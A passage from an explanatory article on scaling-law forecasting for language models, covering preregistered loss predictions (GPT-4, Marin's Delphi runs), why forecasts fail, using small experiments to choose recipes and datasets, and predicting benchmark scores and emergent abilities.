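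OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's coding ability, measured on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that run correctly. OpenAI assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) would fall as a power of compute, and it extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The report's graph shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. According to the text, predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

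This forecast was registered before training ended, but its conditions were favourable. The logarithm of a pass rate is useful only if small models sometimes succeed, and the forecast excluded the hardest problems, on which they hardly ever did. A forecast would be most valuable for those problems, because they require things that no existing model can do.

In a third test, extrapolation would have wrongly predicted a decline in performance. The task, called hindsight neglect, describes a gamble someone took and asks whether it was a good decision. The right answer depends on the odds at the time, but the outcome in the story goes against them. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they grew, but GPT-4 got nearly all the questions right. OpenAI gave the result as an example of an ability that remained hard to predict. The loss curve does not show the scale at which the trend reversed.

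### Tests in the open

Outsiders could not repeat OpenAI's exercise because the company withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data. A group of researchers ran a smaller public test, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They searched 435 configurations for a good training setup, then trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three different collections of text. Their fitted laws predicted the loss of two larger runs, each from experiments with 300 times less compute. One run used 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The other used 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, 32 times the usual ratio. The second result is more useful for companies, which often over-train their models by exceeding that ratio.

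Delphi used the same extrapolation factor on a run more than ten times as large, and the team committed to a prediction beforehand. It also forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Below about 10²¹ FLOP, Delphi models score close to chance on such tests, even while the probability they give to correct answers is rising. Marin therefore first predicted a smoother quantity of this kind, then used results from other developers' models to convert it into a score.

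Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) found in *Hinted Scaling Laws* that fitting a curve directly to the scores works much less well for the same models. Delphi's largest model, whose loss Marin predicted to within 0.2%, answers 25.9% of the GSM8K problems correctly. A standard curve fitted to the scores of models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP missed this by 13 percentage points, half the true value. Adding models of up to 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the target's compute, reduced the error only to 12 points. The forecast came within 3 points when the researchers let a stronger model help the small ones to varying degrees, which lifted their scores above zero and revealed a trend that the curve could fit.

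Marin has since moved to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Training its model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, took about 10²³ FLOP. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the preregistered loss as 2.252, and the site that republished the post adds that the run achieved a lower loss. Another model, Snowball, used slightly more compute. Dial reports that both runs finished within 1% of their targets, with no sudden jumps in loss during training.

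### How small an error of 0.2% is

Stating an error as a percentage of total loss makes it look smaller, since much of the total is irreducible. The Delphi model cards give neither the final loss nor the fitted irreducible loss, but the re-fitted Chinchilla law can stand in for them. For a compute-optimal run of 10²³ FLOP, it predicts a loss of 2.032, of which 0.215 is reducible. An error of 0.2% is then about 0.004 nats, or 1.9% of the reducible loss.

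The error can also be expressed in compute. The loss above the floor is proportional to compute to the power −0.178, so a run whose loss is slightly higher than predicted has only matched the prediction for a run with less compute.

| Loss too high by | Training compute | Share of the loss above the floor | Equivalent waste of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10²³ FLOP | 1.9% | 10% |
| 1% | 10²³ FLOP | 9.5% | 40% |
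| 0.2% | 10²⁵ FLOP | 4% | 20% |
| 1% | 10²⁵ FLOP | 20% | 64% |

By this measure, Delphi's forecast was still very good. Under the same law, loss falls by 0.39 nats between 3 × 10²⁰ and 10²³ FLOP, so an error of 0.004 is about 1% of the improvement the team had to predict. Predicting the loss itself to within 1% is much less impressive than it sounds, because an error of that size could hide the waste of 40% of the compute budget. At larger scales, where less of the loss is left to remove, the same percentage error corresponds to an even larger share of the budget. A laboratory checking whether a run of 10²⁵ FLOP went as planned therefore needs a more accurate forecast than Marin needed at 10²³.

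Luck may have helped Delphi too. The team trained three models with different random starting points at each of the lower budgets but only one at 10²³ FLOP, so it could not measure how much the final loss would vary between repeated runs at that budget.

### What breaks a forecast

The small models predict the large one only if it follows the same recipe, and large runs seldom keep to one recipe for months. Developers often save their scarcest and best text for the end of training, where it has more effect, so small runs must go through the same phases in the same proportions. During the 535-billion-parameter run, Marin updated the mixture of text, later moved to a second phase of it, and twice lengthened the passages the model reads at once. Changing the text can also change the loss without changing the model's ability. Snowball's text contained more code, which is easier to predict than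 prose, so Dial warns that Snowball's training loss is not directly comparable with that of the 129-billion-parameter model.

Marin measures the loss for its registered forecasts on a fixed set of other texts, which removes part of this problem. Its forecast for the 535-billion-parameter model came from runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls this forecast a lower bound on performance because the team meant to keep improving the model as it trained. A result worse than the forecast would therefore count against the curve, but a better one could come from the improvements, an inaccurate curve or both.

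A new architecture usually needs a new scaling curve. In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, Hall (2026) estimates that the 129-billion-parameter model has a theoretical speed-up of 6.7 times over the Delphi recipe. Under the re-fitted Chinchilla law, a speed-up of that size removes 29% of the loss above the floor. So although Delphi's curve had just predicted one large run almost perfectly, it would have predicted a much too high loss for the team's next one.

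Instability is easier to see. In 2025 Marin took a recipe that had worked for a model with 8 billion parameters and used it to train one with 32 billion. Hall admits that the team more or less guessed the hyperparameters. Marin records that training went as expected for about 70,000 steps, although with many more loss spikes than in the smaller model. Some outside observers told the team that the run was doomed and others thought the spikes looked acceptable, which suggests that no one could infer much from them. The loss then became unstable. The team ended up with a good model, but only after departing from the original recipe by changing the architecture in the middle of the run, mainly by adding a normalisation step that keeps the attention scores from growing.

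Before the 535-billion-parameter run, Marin looked for such problems in small models. Dial describes a learning rate for the embedding that had seemed fine. In a run of only 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at that rate, the largest spike in the embedding parameters' gradient (the signal the optimiser uses to change the weights) was about six times the typical value. Raising the rate by a fifth made the largest spike about 60 times the typical value, and raising it by two fifths made it about 700 times. The chosen rate worked, but it was close to one that did not, and a series of small runs at the chosen rate would have produced a smooth curve with no sign of danger. The team changed how it trained the embedding. It also kept a penalty on very large output scores after finding that the loss blew up without it in over-trained models, a fault that might not have appeared in a series of purely compute-optimal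 runs.

Some faults are bugs. In one case, a numerical error made the size of the output layer's weights collapse about once in 10,000 steps, in about one run in ten. The worst bugs leak a little information about the next token into the model's input. This can happen when the program normalises values, or picks the highest ones, across a whole passage, including the part the model has not reached yet. A small model may lack the capacity to exploit the leak, so its loss looks normal. A large model learns to exploit it, then fails when it has to generate text, because the next token does not exist yet. A formula fitted to small models cannot predict this failure. Engineers find such bugs by knowing where they tend to occur and by watching many measurements besides the loss. They pass on much of this knowledge informally.

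Badly scaled settings are harder to notice than spikes or crashes because the loss still falls smoothly. It stays slightly above the forecast, however, and the gap widens with each larger model. Without a forecast, the engineers would have no reason to suspect a problem, so detecting these errors may be the most practical benefit of writing one down.

### When the curve bends

A forecast can also fail when every run has gone well, if the formula has the wrong shape. The most common mistake is to leave out the floor. Suppose that losses follow the re-fitted Chinchilla law exactly, and a researcher draws a straight line on logarithmic axes through the values at 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The line predicts a loss of 1.71 at 10²³ FLOP. The true value is 2.03, and no amount of compute could bring the loss down to 1.71, because the floor is 1.82. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, which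 applies the method to a later stage of training on mathematical text, lets readers compare fits with and without a floor. It also shows that the fit with a floor gets worse as readers remove the largest of the small runs, because these runs provide most of the information about how the curve bends.

Other bends have nothing to do with a floor. Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed a more flexible formula in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), made of power-law segments joined by smooth breaks. With one break it is

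y = a + b x^(−c₀) (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where x is the scale and y is the error or score. Well below the break at x = d, the curve above its limit a has slope −c₀ on logarithmic axes. Well above d the slope becomes −(c₀ + c₁), and f sets how gradual the change is. With enough breaks, the formula can describe curves that fall, rise and fall again, as well as tasks on which models improve suddenly after a long plateau.

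The formula also shows why nobody can forecast a distant break. When x is much smaller than d, the last bracket is almost exactly one, so d and c₁ have no visible effect on y. Measurements from that region fit equally well whether the break is a hundred times further up, a million times further up or absent. This has mattered less than it might have for pretraining loss, where there was no unexpected break in OpenAI's ten-thousandfold extrapolation or Delphi's 300-fold one. Breaks seem to be more common in scores on particular tasks, such as hindsight neglect.

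### The forecasts nobody sees

Most companies that train the largest models don't publish their forecasts, and those that do can choose which ones to show. OpenAI reported its successful prediction after GPT-4 was finished. A laboratory has little reason to announce that a run missed its target, and it may restart the run or abandon the model before naming it. Published forecasts are therefore likely to look more accurate than forecasts in general, although nobody outside the laboratories can estimate by how much. Choshen and colleagues had no stake in how any one model turned out, and the best typical error in their test was about 4%, some twenty times Delphi's. Delphi's tighter control over its runs must explain part of that gap, and selective publication may also contribute.

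Marin's record is less open to this doubt, since the team posts its forecasts publicly before training and streams the losses live. Its troubles with the 32-billion-parameter model are public too. But Marin is a single team with three completed runs at about 10²³ FLOP, a two-hundredth of GPT-4's compute. Its 535-billion-parameter run, which finished pretraining on 5 November 2026, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eighth of GPT-4's. About two weeks after that run launched, Hall wrote that it was going "almost boringly well" and matching the predictions.

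Part of the reason was the cautious design. Dial explains that the two earlier mixture-of-experts runs had provided evidence of stability, which any large change to their architecture would have thrown away, so a new idea had to offer a bigger advantage to be worth including. Marin wanted a dependable model by December and could pass over some promising ideas. A company trying to overtake its rivals has more reason to risk including them, and if it does, its forecasts are less likely to hold.

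## Choosing between research ideas with small experiments

Before a laboratory fixes the recipe for a large run, it has to decide which new ideas to include. Testing every idea at full size would cost far too much, so researchers test ideas on small models and keep the best ones. For this to work, the ideas must rank in the same order on large models as on small ones, which is a different requirement from forecasting accurately. Forecasts that are all 5% too high still give the right ranking, but even very good forecasts can put two nearly equal ideas in the wrong order.

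### Comparing curves instead of points

The quickest test is to train one model with the old recipe and one with the new, using the same compute, and keep the recipe with the lower loss. A comparison by scaling law takes more runs:

1. Train models with each recipe at several small budgets, tuning the settings every time.
2. Fit a curve to the best losses of each recipe.
3. Read off the new recipe's loss at the budget of interest.
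4. Find the compute that the old recipe would need to reach that loss, and divide it by the budget.

The result is the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 2 means the old recipe would need twice the compute to match the new one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain as a function of compute, because an idea can help more in a large run than in a small one.

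In an invented example, an old recipe has a loss of 1.8 + 1.20 x^(−0.15) and a new one has a loss of 1.8 + 1.30 x^(−0.17), where x is the compute in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP. The new recipe has a higher loss at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but its loss falls faster as compute increases.

| Training compute | Loss, old recipe | Loss, new recipe | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3.00 | 3.10 | 0.59 |
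| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2.65 | 2.68 | 0.80 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.40 | 2.39 | 1.1 |
| 10²² FLOP | 2.10 | 2.07 | 2.0 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.95 | 1.92 | 3.7 |

A team that compared single runs at 10¹⁹ FLOP would reject the new recipe. At 10²⁴ FLOP, keeping the old recipe would waste nearly three quarters of the team's compute, although the two losses differ by only 0.03 nats. Researchers therefore prefer to express gains as compute saved.

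A team that compared curves would see the gap narrow between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP and could predict that the curves will cross, but it would need very precise measurements. If the new recipe's measured loss at 10¹⁹ FLOP were 0.03 nats too high, an error of about 1%, a team that fitted a curve through the first two points would predict that the recipes have equal loss at 10²⁴ FLOP, even if it knew the floor exactly.

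If two curves have the same floor and the same slope, the gain is the same at every scale, so a test at one scale is enough. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues found equal slopes for the architectures they compared. But a team with a new idea can't assume equal slopes and has to measure them.

### How much tuning small models need

Measuring slopes on small models has a poor reputation, and Lourie and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, investigated why. They trained more than 3,800 models of seven sizes, each with a random combination of seven settings, such as the learning rate, batch size and weight decay. They fitted a scaling law to the lowest losses among models with 4 to 34 million parameters, used models with 67 and 134 million to make decisions about the method, and kept the 268-million-parameter models for a final test.

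The number of combinations tried at each size mattered most. With four, no law was visible, and 16 were still too few to estimate one reliably. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly. With 256, it extrapolated accurately to the larger models.

Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would all miss that range 72% of the time at the smaller size and 27% of the time at the larger. Even a model within the range can have a much worse loss than the best one, since 0.1 bits per character is nearly 0.3 nats per token if a token averages four characters. The usual handful of tries at each size is therefore likely to leave the smallest models badly tuned and make the fitted curve too steep.

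Errors at the ends of the fitted range shift the prediction most. Lourie and colleagues show this for the simple case where the researcher knows the loss floor and fits a straight line on logarithmic axes. By their formula, with four models that each double the size of the last, a 1% error in the largest model's reducible loss shifts the prediction by 1.6% for a model three doublings larger and by 3.7% for one ten doublings larger. An error in the smallest model's loss shifts the prediction almost as much in the opposite direction, while errors in the middle two have less effect.

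The models that need the most tuning also take the least compute to train. When tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. A 4-million-parameter run takes less than an hour on one GPU. The search also gets easier as models grow. The settings interact, and the number of independent directions in which they affect the loss falls to about one in the larger models. With four such directions, halving the expected tuning error takes four times as many random tries, but with one it takes only about 1.4 times as many.

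Once a scaling law was visible, choosing the best settings separately for each amount of training text also halved the squared error on the test models, and decaying the learning rate cut it by 98%. Porian and colleagues had found that decay made little difference to the best split between parameters and tokens, but it evidently matters a great deal for predicting the loss.

### Why long extrapolation still fails

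The successful test covered an eightfold increase in model size. To test longer extrapolations, Lourie and colleagues refitted the law to several independent samples, each based on 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed closely near the data but diverged at larger model sizes, because the estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely.

At a large enough scale, the predicted loss is almost equal to the estimated floor. A team that picks the recipe with the lowest predicted loss at such a scale is therefore in effect picking the one with the lowest estimated floor, which experiments on small models can't reliably estimate even when the models are well tuned.

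Lourie and colleagues tested their method on where to place a transformer's normalisation layers, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. These layers rescale the signals in the network to keep them in a steady range. The original 2017 design, called post-norm, normalises after adding a block's output to its input. A 2018 design, called pre-norm, normalises before the block. An influential 2019 study found pre-norm better in most settings but post-norm better for machine translation with plentiful data. A theoretical analysis settled the question in 2020 by showing that pre-norm gives better gradients at the start of training.

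The team trained both designs at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, fitting on the first two sizes and checking the fit on the third. They tried 128 combinations of settings at each size for pre-norm. Post-norm needed more tuning, so they tried about 512 at each of the smaller sizes. By their estimate, the comparison took about as much compute as five training runs of a billion-parameter model. Pre-norm had lower loss and was easier to tune at every size they tested. Good settings for post-norm became only slightly more common as the models grew, which suggested that it would be difficult to scale up.

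The extrapolated curves were less conclusive. When the researchers fitted a separate floor for each design, post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm, at scales beyond any they had trained. With a shared floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. Both fits predicted the 134-million-parameter models about equally well, so the researchers could not tell from the data which was right. They chose pre-norm because it did better at scales near the data, where the curves are most reliable, and because a design is of little use if nobody can find good settings for it.

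That agrees with what the field decided, but the researchers knew of that decision before they began. A team in 2018 that trusted the separate floors could have chosen post-norm for its largest models. The case supports using small experiments as evidence for an informed judgement, and it is a good reason not to decide from the fitted curve alone.

### Choosing between datasets

Loss was a fair way to compare the two designs because all the models learned from the same text. Lourie and colleagues found that, on simple benchmarks, models with equal loss had similar scores, whichever design they used. A design with a better curve therefore needs less compute to reach any given ability, even if nobody can predict which abilities a given loss will bring.

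Changing the training text breaks this link. Models learn different things from code than from school textbooks, so two models can predict some reference text equally well and differ greatly on a science test. Models also predict the reference text better when their training data resembles it, which biases the comparison. Researchers choosing between datasets therefore have to look at benchmark scores, but small models do badly on most benchmarks.

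Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often small training runs can be used to identify the better of two datasets. They trained 1,050 models, using 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to a billion parameters, and three random starting points for each combination of dataset and size. They trained every model on 100 tokens per parameter and tested it on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For each of the 300 possible pairs of datasets, the better dataset was the one with the higher average score at a billion parameters. Random guessing would be right half the time.

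Ranking the datasets by the scores of models with 150 million parameters identified the better dataset in about 80% of pairs, and each of these runs took about 2% of the compute of a billion-parameter run. The measure counts every mistake equally, however small the difference between the two datasets, so many of the remaining 20%, or about 60 pairs, may have been nearly tied. Even at a billion parameters, scores from repeated runs on the same data could vary, with a standard deviation of up to two percentage points on most benchmarks.

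The team also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to the scores, and none beat the simple ranking with the same compute. Scaling laws can in principle predict crossings, which a ranking at one size can't. The fitted curves did cross often, but Magnusson and colleagues found it hard to tell real crossings from noise, and the success of the simple ranking suggests that there were few real ones. Fitting a law also uses compute on several small models that could have gone into one larger and more informative model.

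The result is consistent with the work on tuning. *DataDecide* set the batch size and learning rate by formula rather than searching for them, and it needed a second fitted curve, from loss to accuracy, to predict benchmark scores. Evidence from Lourie and colleagues suggests that one combination of settings per model size is far too few to fit a reliable scaling law at the smallest sizes. It is an open question whether trying hundreds of combinations for each of the 25 datasets would have helped enough to justify the extra compute.

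The simple ranking was also tested over a relatively small increase in compute, a factor of about 44 from 150 million to a billion parameters. A frontier laboratory may need its choice to hold when compute grows by a factor of thousands. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which the order reversed. Filtering out low-quality text helped models trained with little compute, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all.

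### Getting more information from small models

A benchmark ranks datasets more reliably when their scores differ by more than the noise between runs. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, gave consistent rankings with 100,000 times less compute than the target run. Rankings from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were little better than guesses until the target models themselves were partway through training.

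Magnusson and colleagues ranked datasets more accurately by using the probability that a model assigns to the right answer. As with the Delphi models, this probability can rise while the score is still near chance. With this measure, rankings from small runs using 0.01% of the target compute were right about which dataset was better more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, including MMLU and the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP. On the programming tests, ranking by ordinary scores from runs of that size was close to guessing. Using probabilities did not help on two sets of mathematics problems, and ordinary scores tended to give more accurate rankings when the small runs used at least a tenth of the target compute.

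Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, had the small model read a worked solution instead of answering the question. At every token, they recorded how highly the model had ranked the solution's token, how uncertain it was, and similar quantities. They built 80 candidate measures by combining ten of these quantities with eight ways of weighting the tokens. On the *DataDecide* models, the best measure was how often the solution's token was among the model's top five guesses, with more weight given to common tokens. It ranked more than 85% of pairs correctly using models with only 4 million parameters, which took about a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. Ranking by benchmark scores needed more than a tenth of the target compute to do as well.

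The saving is very large, but a laboratory may not get all of it, because Patel and colleagues selected the best of their 80 measures after seeing how each one performed, and the best measure differed from one kind of decision to another. In their other main test, which was stricter, they chose how to combine the measures using four reasoning benchmarks, then ranked 18 existing models on two others. The rank correlation with the true order averaged 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. The poor result for loss is expected, because the models came from different developers and had learned from different data, and loss is not a reliable guide to ability across such models.

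Hints can also reduce the number of attempts needed to compare models. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that showing models part of a worked solution widens the gaps between their scores while mostly preserving their order. For models that were almost indistinguishable, one attempt per problem with a hint gave as accurate a ranking as five attempts without. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, hints raised Kendall's τ (the share of model pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) by 0.33, which means about 17 more pairs in every hundred were ranked correctly. The method helps researchers rank models they have already trained, but not predict whether the order will change at a larger scale.

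### Ideas whose value grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues found that most useful ideas have a constant gain but the most valuable ones do not, so crossing curves are more than a minor problem. They trained three kinds of small language model: a modern transformer, a transformer with the components of an early one, and an LSTM, the dominant kind of language model before transformers, which reads text one token at a time. The two transformers improved with compute at almost the same rate. The newer activation functions, position encodings and normalisation layers each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and that reduction hardly changed with scale.

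The gain from replacing the LSTM with a transformer grew with scale. It rose from 7.9 times for the weakest models tested to 29 times for better ones. The fitted curves put it at about 77 times for 2017 training budgets and, by extrapolation, 352 times for a typical 2023 budget of about 10²² FLOP. Chinchilla's correction of Kaplan's advice also became more valuable with scale. It made little difference over the range that Kaplan's team had tested but saved a factor of 3.7 by 2023. All the other changes together contributed a factor of 2.6.

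These gains multiply to about 3,360 times. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same ideas would have produced a gain of only about 20 times, so a group that never trained anything larger would have seen very little of the progress.

The figure of 352 is uncertain because it comes from transformers with at most 29 million parameters and LSTMs with at most 21 million, and it assumes that both have the same irreducible loss. The same assumption determined whether pre-norm or post-norm came out ahead. Researchers also know less about tuning LSTMs at different scales, and better settings might have narrowed the gap. The increase from 7.9 to 29 depends much less on extrapolation, and it is enough to show that the transformer, one of the most important ideas in the field, looked several times less valuable in the smallest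 experiments than in larger ones.

Mixture-of-experts models may be another such idea. Gundlach and colleagues treat their gain as a constant factor of two, based on earlier studies. Forethought's notes cite two papers that found larger gains, 7 times at 10²² FLOP and 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP. These two estimates differ, but in both papers the gain grows with compute.

A group that can run only small experiments is at a disadvantage in finding ideas as well as in using them. At small scale, a careful researcher can often tune the old method until it matches a promising new one. With more compute, the new method's advantage may become too large to miss. Forethought's example is that even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. Gundlach and colleagues add that some ideas may make small models worse but large ones better, so a group that tests at only one small size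 would reject them.

Such a group can improve its chances by testing at several sizes, with thorough tuning, and checking whether the slopes differ. In the invented example above, this would have revealed the better recipe, but only if the losses were accurate to well within 1%. The group should also test ideas in combination. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains of the changes they had tested and got 21.7 times, but a model with all the changes gained only 7.9 times. Many of the changes presumably fix overlapping problems, so a laboratory that adopts the winners of separate tests will usually gain less than it expects.

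### How often laboratories measure their progress

Gains that grow with compute also complicate estimates of how fast AI methods are improving. If a laboratory discovers an idea and then uses a thousand times more compute, part of the gain it later measures comes from the compute. This matters for the argument that AI systems could set off very rapid progress by automating AI research while the supply of chips stays nearly fixed. Under those conditions, new methods would not get the extra gain from larger runs.

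Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but argues that the error is probably small. In Davidson's example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another, using better methods, with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The company then uses the scaling curve for its 2025 methods to estimate how much compute they would have needed to match the new model. If the answer is 10²⁶ FLOP, the 2026 methods are about 3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of the larger budget, the company could train a model with the 2026 methods on 10²⁵ FLOP and compare again. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain falls to 2.5 times.

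The correction is small because compute only tripled between the two measurements. In the example with invented recipes, the new recipe's gain likewise rises only from 2.0 to 2.3 between 10²² and 3 × 10²² FLOP, but from 0.59 to 3.7 between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that measures its progress every few months against its own recent methods will see little of the inflation that affects comparisons with an LSTM.

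Davidson says that the numbers are illustrative and that this account of how companies measure their progress is a guess, and asks the companies to publish the comparison at fixed compute. Without it, outsiders can't tell how large the correction is. The reply also applies only to ideas that have been used in a large model. If a laboratory rejects an idea after a bad result at 10²⁰ FLOP, the laboratory's later measurements will not include the idea's value at 10²⁵ FLOP.

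## From predicted loss to what a model can do

A laboratory that has chosen its training recipe and forecast its model's loss still does not know what the model will be able to do. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued in the Anthropic paper *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that predictable loss encourages companies to build larger models because it lowers the risk of the investment, while unpredictable abilities make it hard to foresee the consequences of releasing the models.

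Ganguli and colleagues' clearest example of an abrupt gain in ability is arithmetic. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 80% for the 175-billion-parameter model, although loss fell smoothly over the same range. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and arithmetic is a tiny part of that text, so accuracy at arithmetic can change quickly without noticeably changing the average. Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting specific abilities to forecasting the weather, which is harder for one day than for a whole season.

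### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that they call emergent, meaning that larger models have them and smaller ones don't. Scores on tests of these abilities stay near chance over a wide range of training compute and then climb well above it. Techniques can emerge in the same way. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more.

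Experts can also misjudge why a curve is flat. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. OpenAI suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute.

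The compute at which an ability appears also depends on the model's training data and design. Wei and colleagues note that better data can lower it. When one team trained models to follow written instructions, those with 8 billion parameters or fewer got worse at new tasks, and only much larger ones improved. Soon afterwards, another team got the same benefit from smaller models of a different design.

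### How scoring creates jumps

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, so it can hide steady improvement. If a task has ten independent steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, its chance of completing the task is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one step right (p) | Chance of getting all ten right (p¹⁰) | −log(p¹⁰) |
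|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 5.1 |
| 0.70 | 2.8% | 3.6 |
| 0.80 | 10.7% | 2.2 |
| 0.90 | 34.9% | 1.1 |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 0.5 |

The score for the whole task rises by less than 3 percentage points as p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, but by 49 points as p rises from 0.8 to 0.95. On a test of 100 problems, models with p at 0.5 and at 0.6 would both probably score zero, so the test would show no progress between them. The last column falls steadily from the start, which is why OpenAI extrapolated the logarithm of the pass rate when it forecast GPT-4's coding ability. But measuring very small success rates takes many attempts, unless the researcher scores the steps separately.

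Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were flat. They still thought the explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. They also couldn't tell from the improving loss at what scale the score would start to rise. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also concludes that smoother measures remove only some of the jumps. In some of the remaining cases, training runs that differ only in their random starting point fall into two separate groups.

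Even where the reply is right, it doesn't help a user who needs all ten steps. A program with one broken function may not run at all, so the program becomes useful about as suddenly as the middle column suggests. Even if p improves smoothly, forecasters can predict that moment only if they forecast p very accurately. A forecaster who expects p to be 0.93 when it is really 0.95 will predict that the model completes 48% of the tasks instead of 60%. The relative error grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Real models can sometimes notice and correct their own mistakes, so the formula may underestimate their success on long tasks, but then the forecaster has to predict that ability too.

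### The trouble with wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, which is that a forecast of the right answer's probability isn't enough to predict the score. A common way to score these tests is to count a question as correct if the model gives the right answer a higher probability than any other option, so the score depends on the wrong answers too. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most probable wrong answer 3%, and a larger model gives them 6% and 7%. The probability of the right answer has tripled, but the larger model still gets the question wrong. It would get the question right if the probabilities were 12% and 11%. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) lists this dependence on the wrong answers among the differences between multiple-choice tests and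 tests in which the model writes its own solution.

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) trained models using Mamba, an architecture quite different from the transformer, and tested them on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. The models' accuracy never rose above chance, but their loss on the correct answers followed a power law as closely as it did on other tests.

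### Forecasting a score in two stages

Most forecasters use an intermediate quantity. They fit a scaling law from compute to something that improves smoothly, usually the loss on the correct answers, and then fit a second curve from that loss to the score. The usual second curve is the logistic function:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

L is the loss on the correct answers, b is the score from guessing, and b + a is the highest attainable score. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between b and b + a, and k sets how steeply the score rises as the loss falls. Meta used this method for its Llama 3 models, and Marin used a version of it for Delphi.

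Small models that score at chance still provide data for the first curve. Fitting the second curve requires models that score above chance, so a laboratory may have to use other developers' results. It also requires an intermediate quantity that tracks the score, and it isn't obvious what that quantity should be when the test is to write programs.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried one candidate, the probability that a model gives to a worked reference solution. They tested the Pythia models, a public series with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of competition problems. The relation between this probability and the pass rate was so stable that models trained with a hundred-thousandth of the largest model's compute were enough to estimate it. But a forecaster would still need to predict the probability for a model that doesn't exist yet.

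The same paper also fitted pass rates on GSM8K directly to compute. This worked only when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute, and even then the error was about 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. For a true pass rate of 5%, that means a forecast between 3.7% and 6.7%. Extrapolating much further would have been unwise. With one attempt per problem, the fitted curve implies that models of this kind can never solve more than about 14% of the problems. A formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens, fitted to the same models, implies a ceiling of about 2%. With a few hundred attempts per problem, both ceilings disappear.

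### Going straight from compute to accuracy

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue for leaving out the intermediate stage. Their law, developed at Apple, is

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is the accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. This formula has only two constants to fit, but it can produce the S-shaped curves that look like emergence. Take an invented test with four options per question, on which a model trained with 10²¹ FLOP scores 40%, and let α be 0.3. The law then gives 25% at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 28% at 10²⁰, 58% at 10²² and 75% at 10²³. A researcher who had only the first two models would see almost nothing happening.

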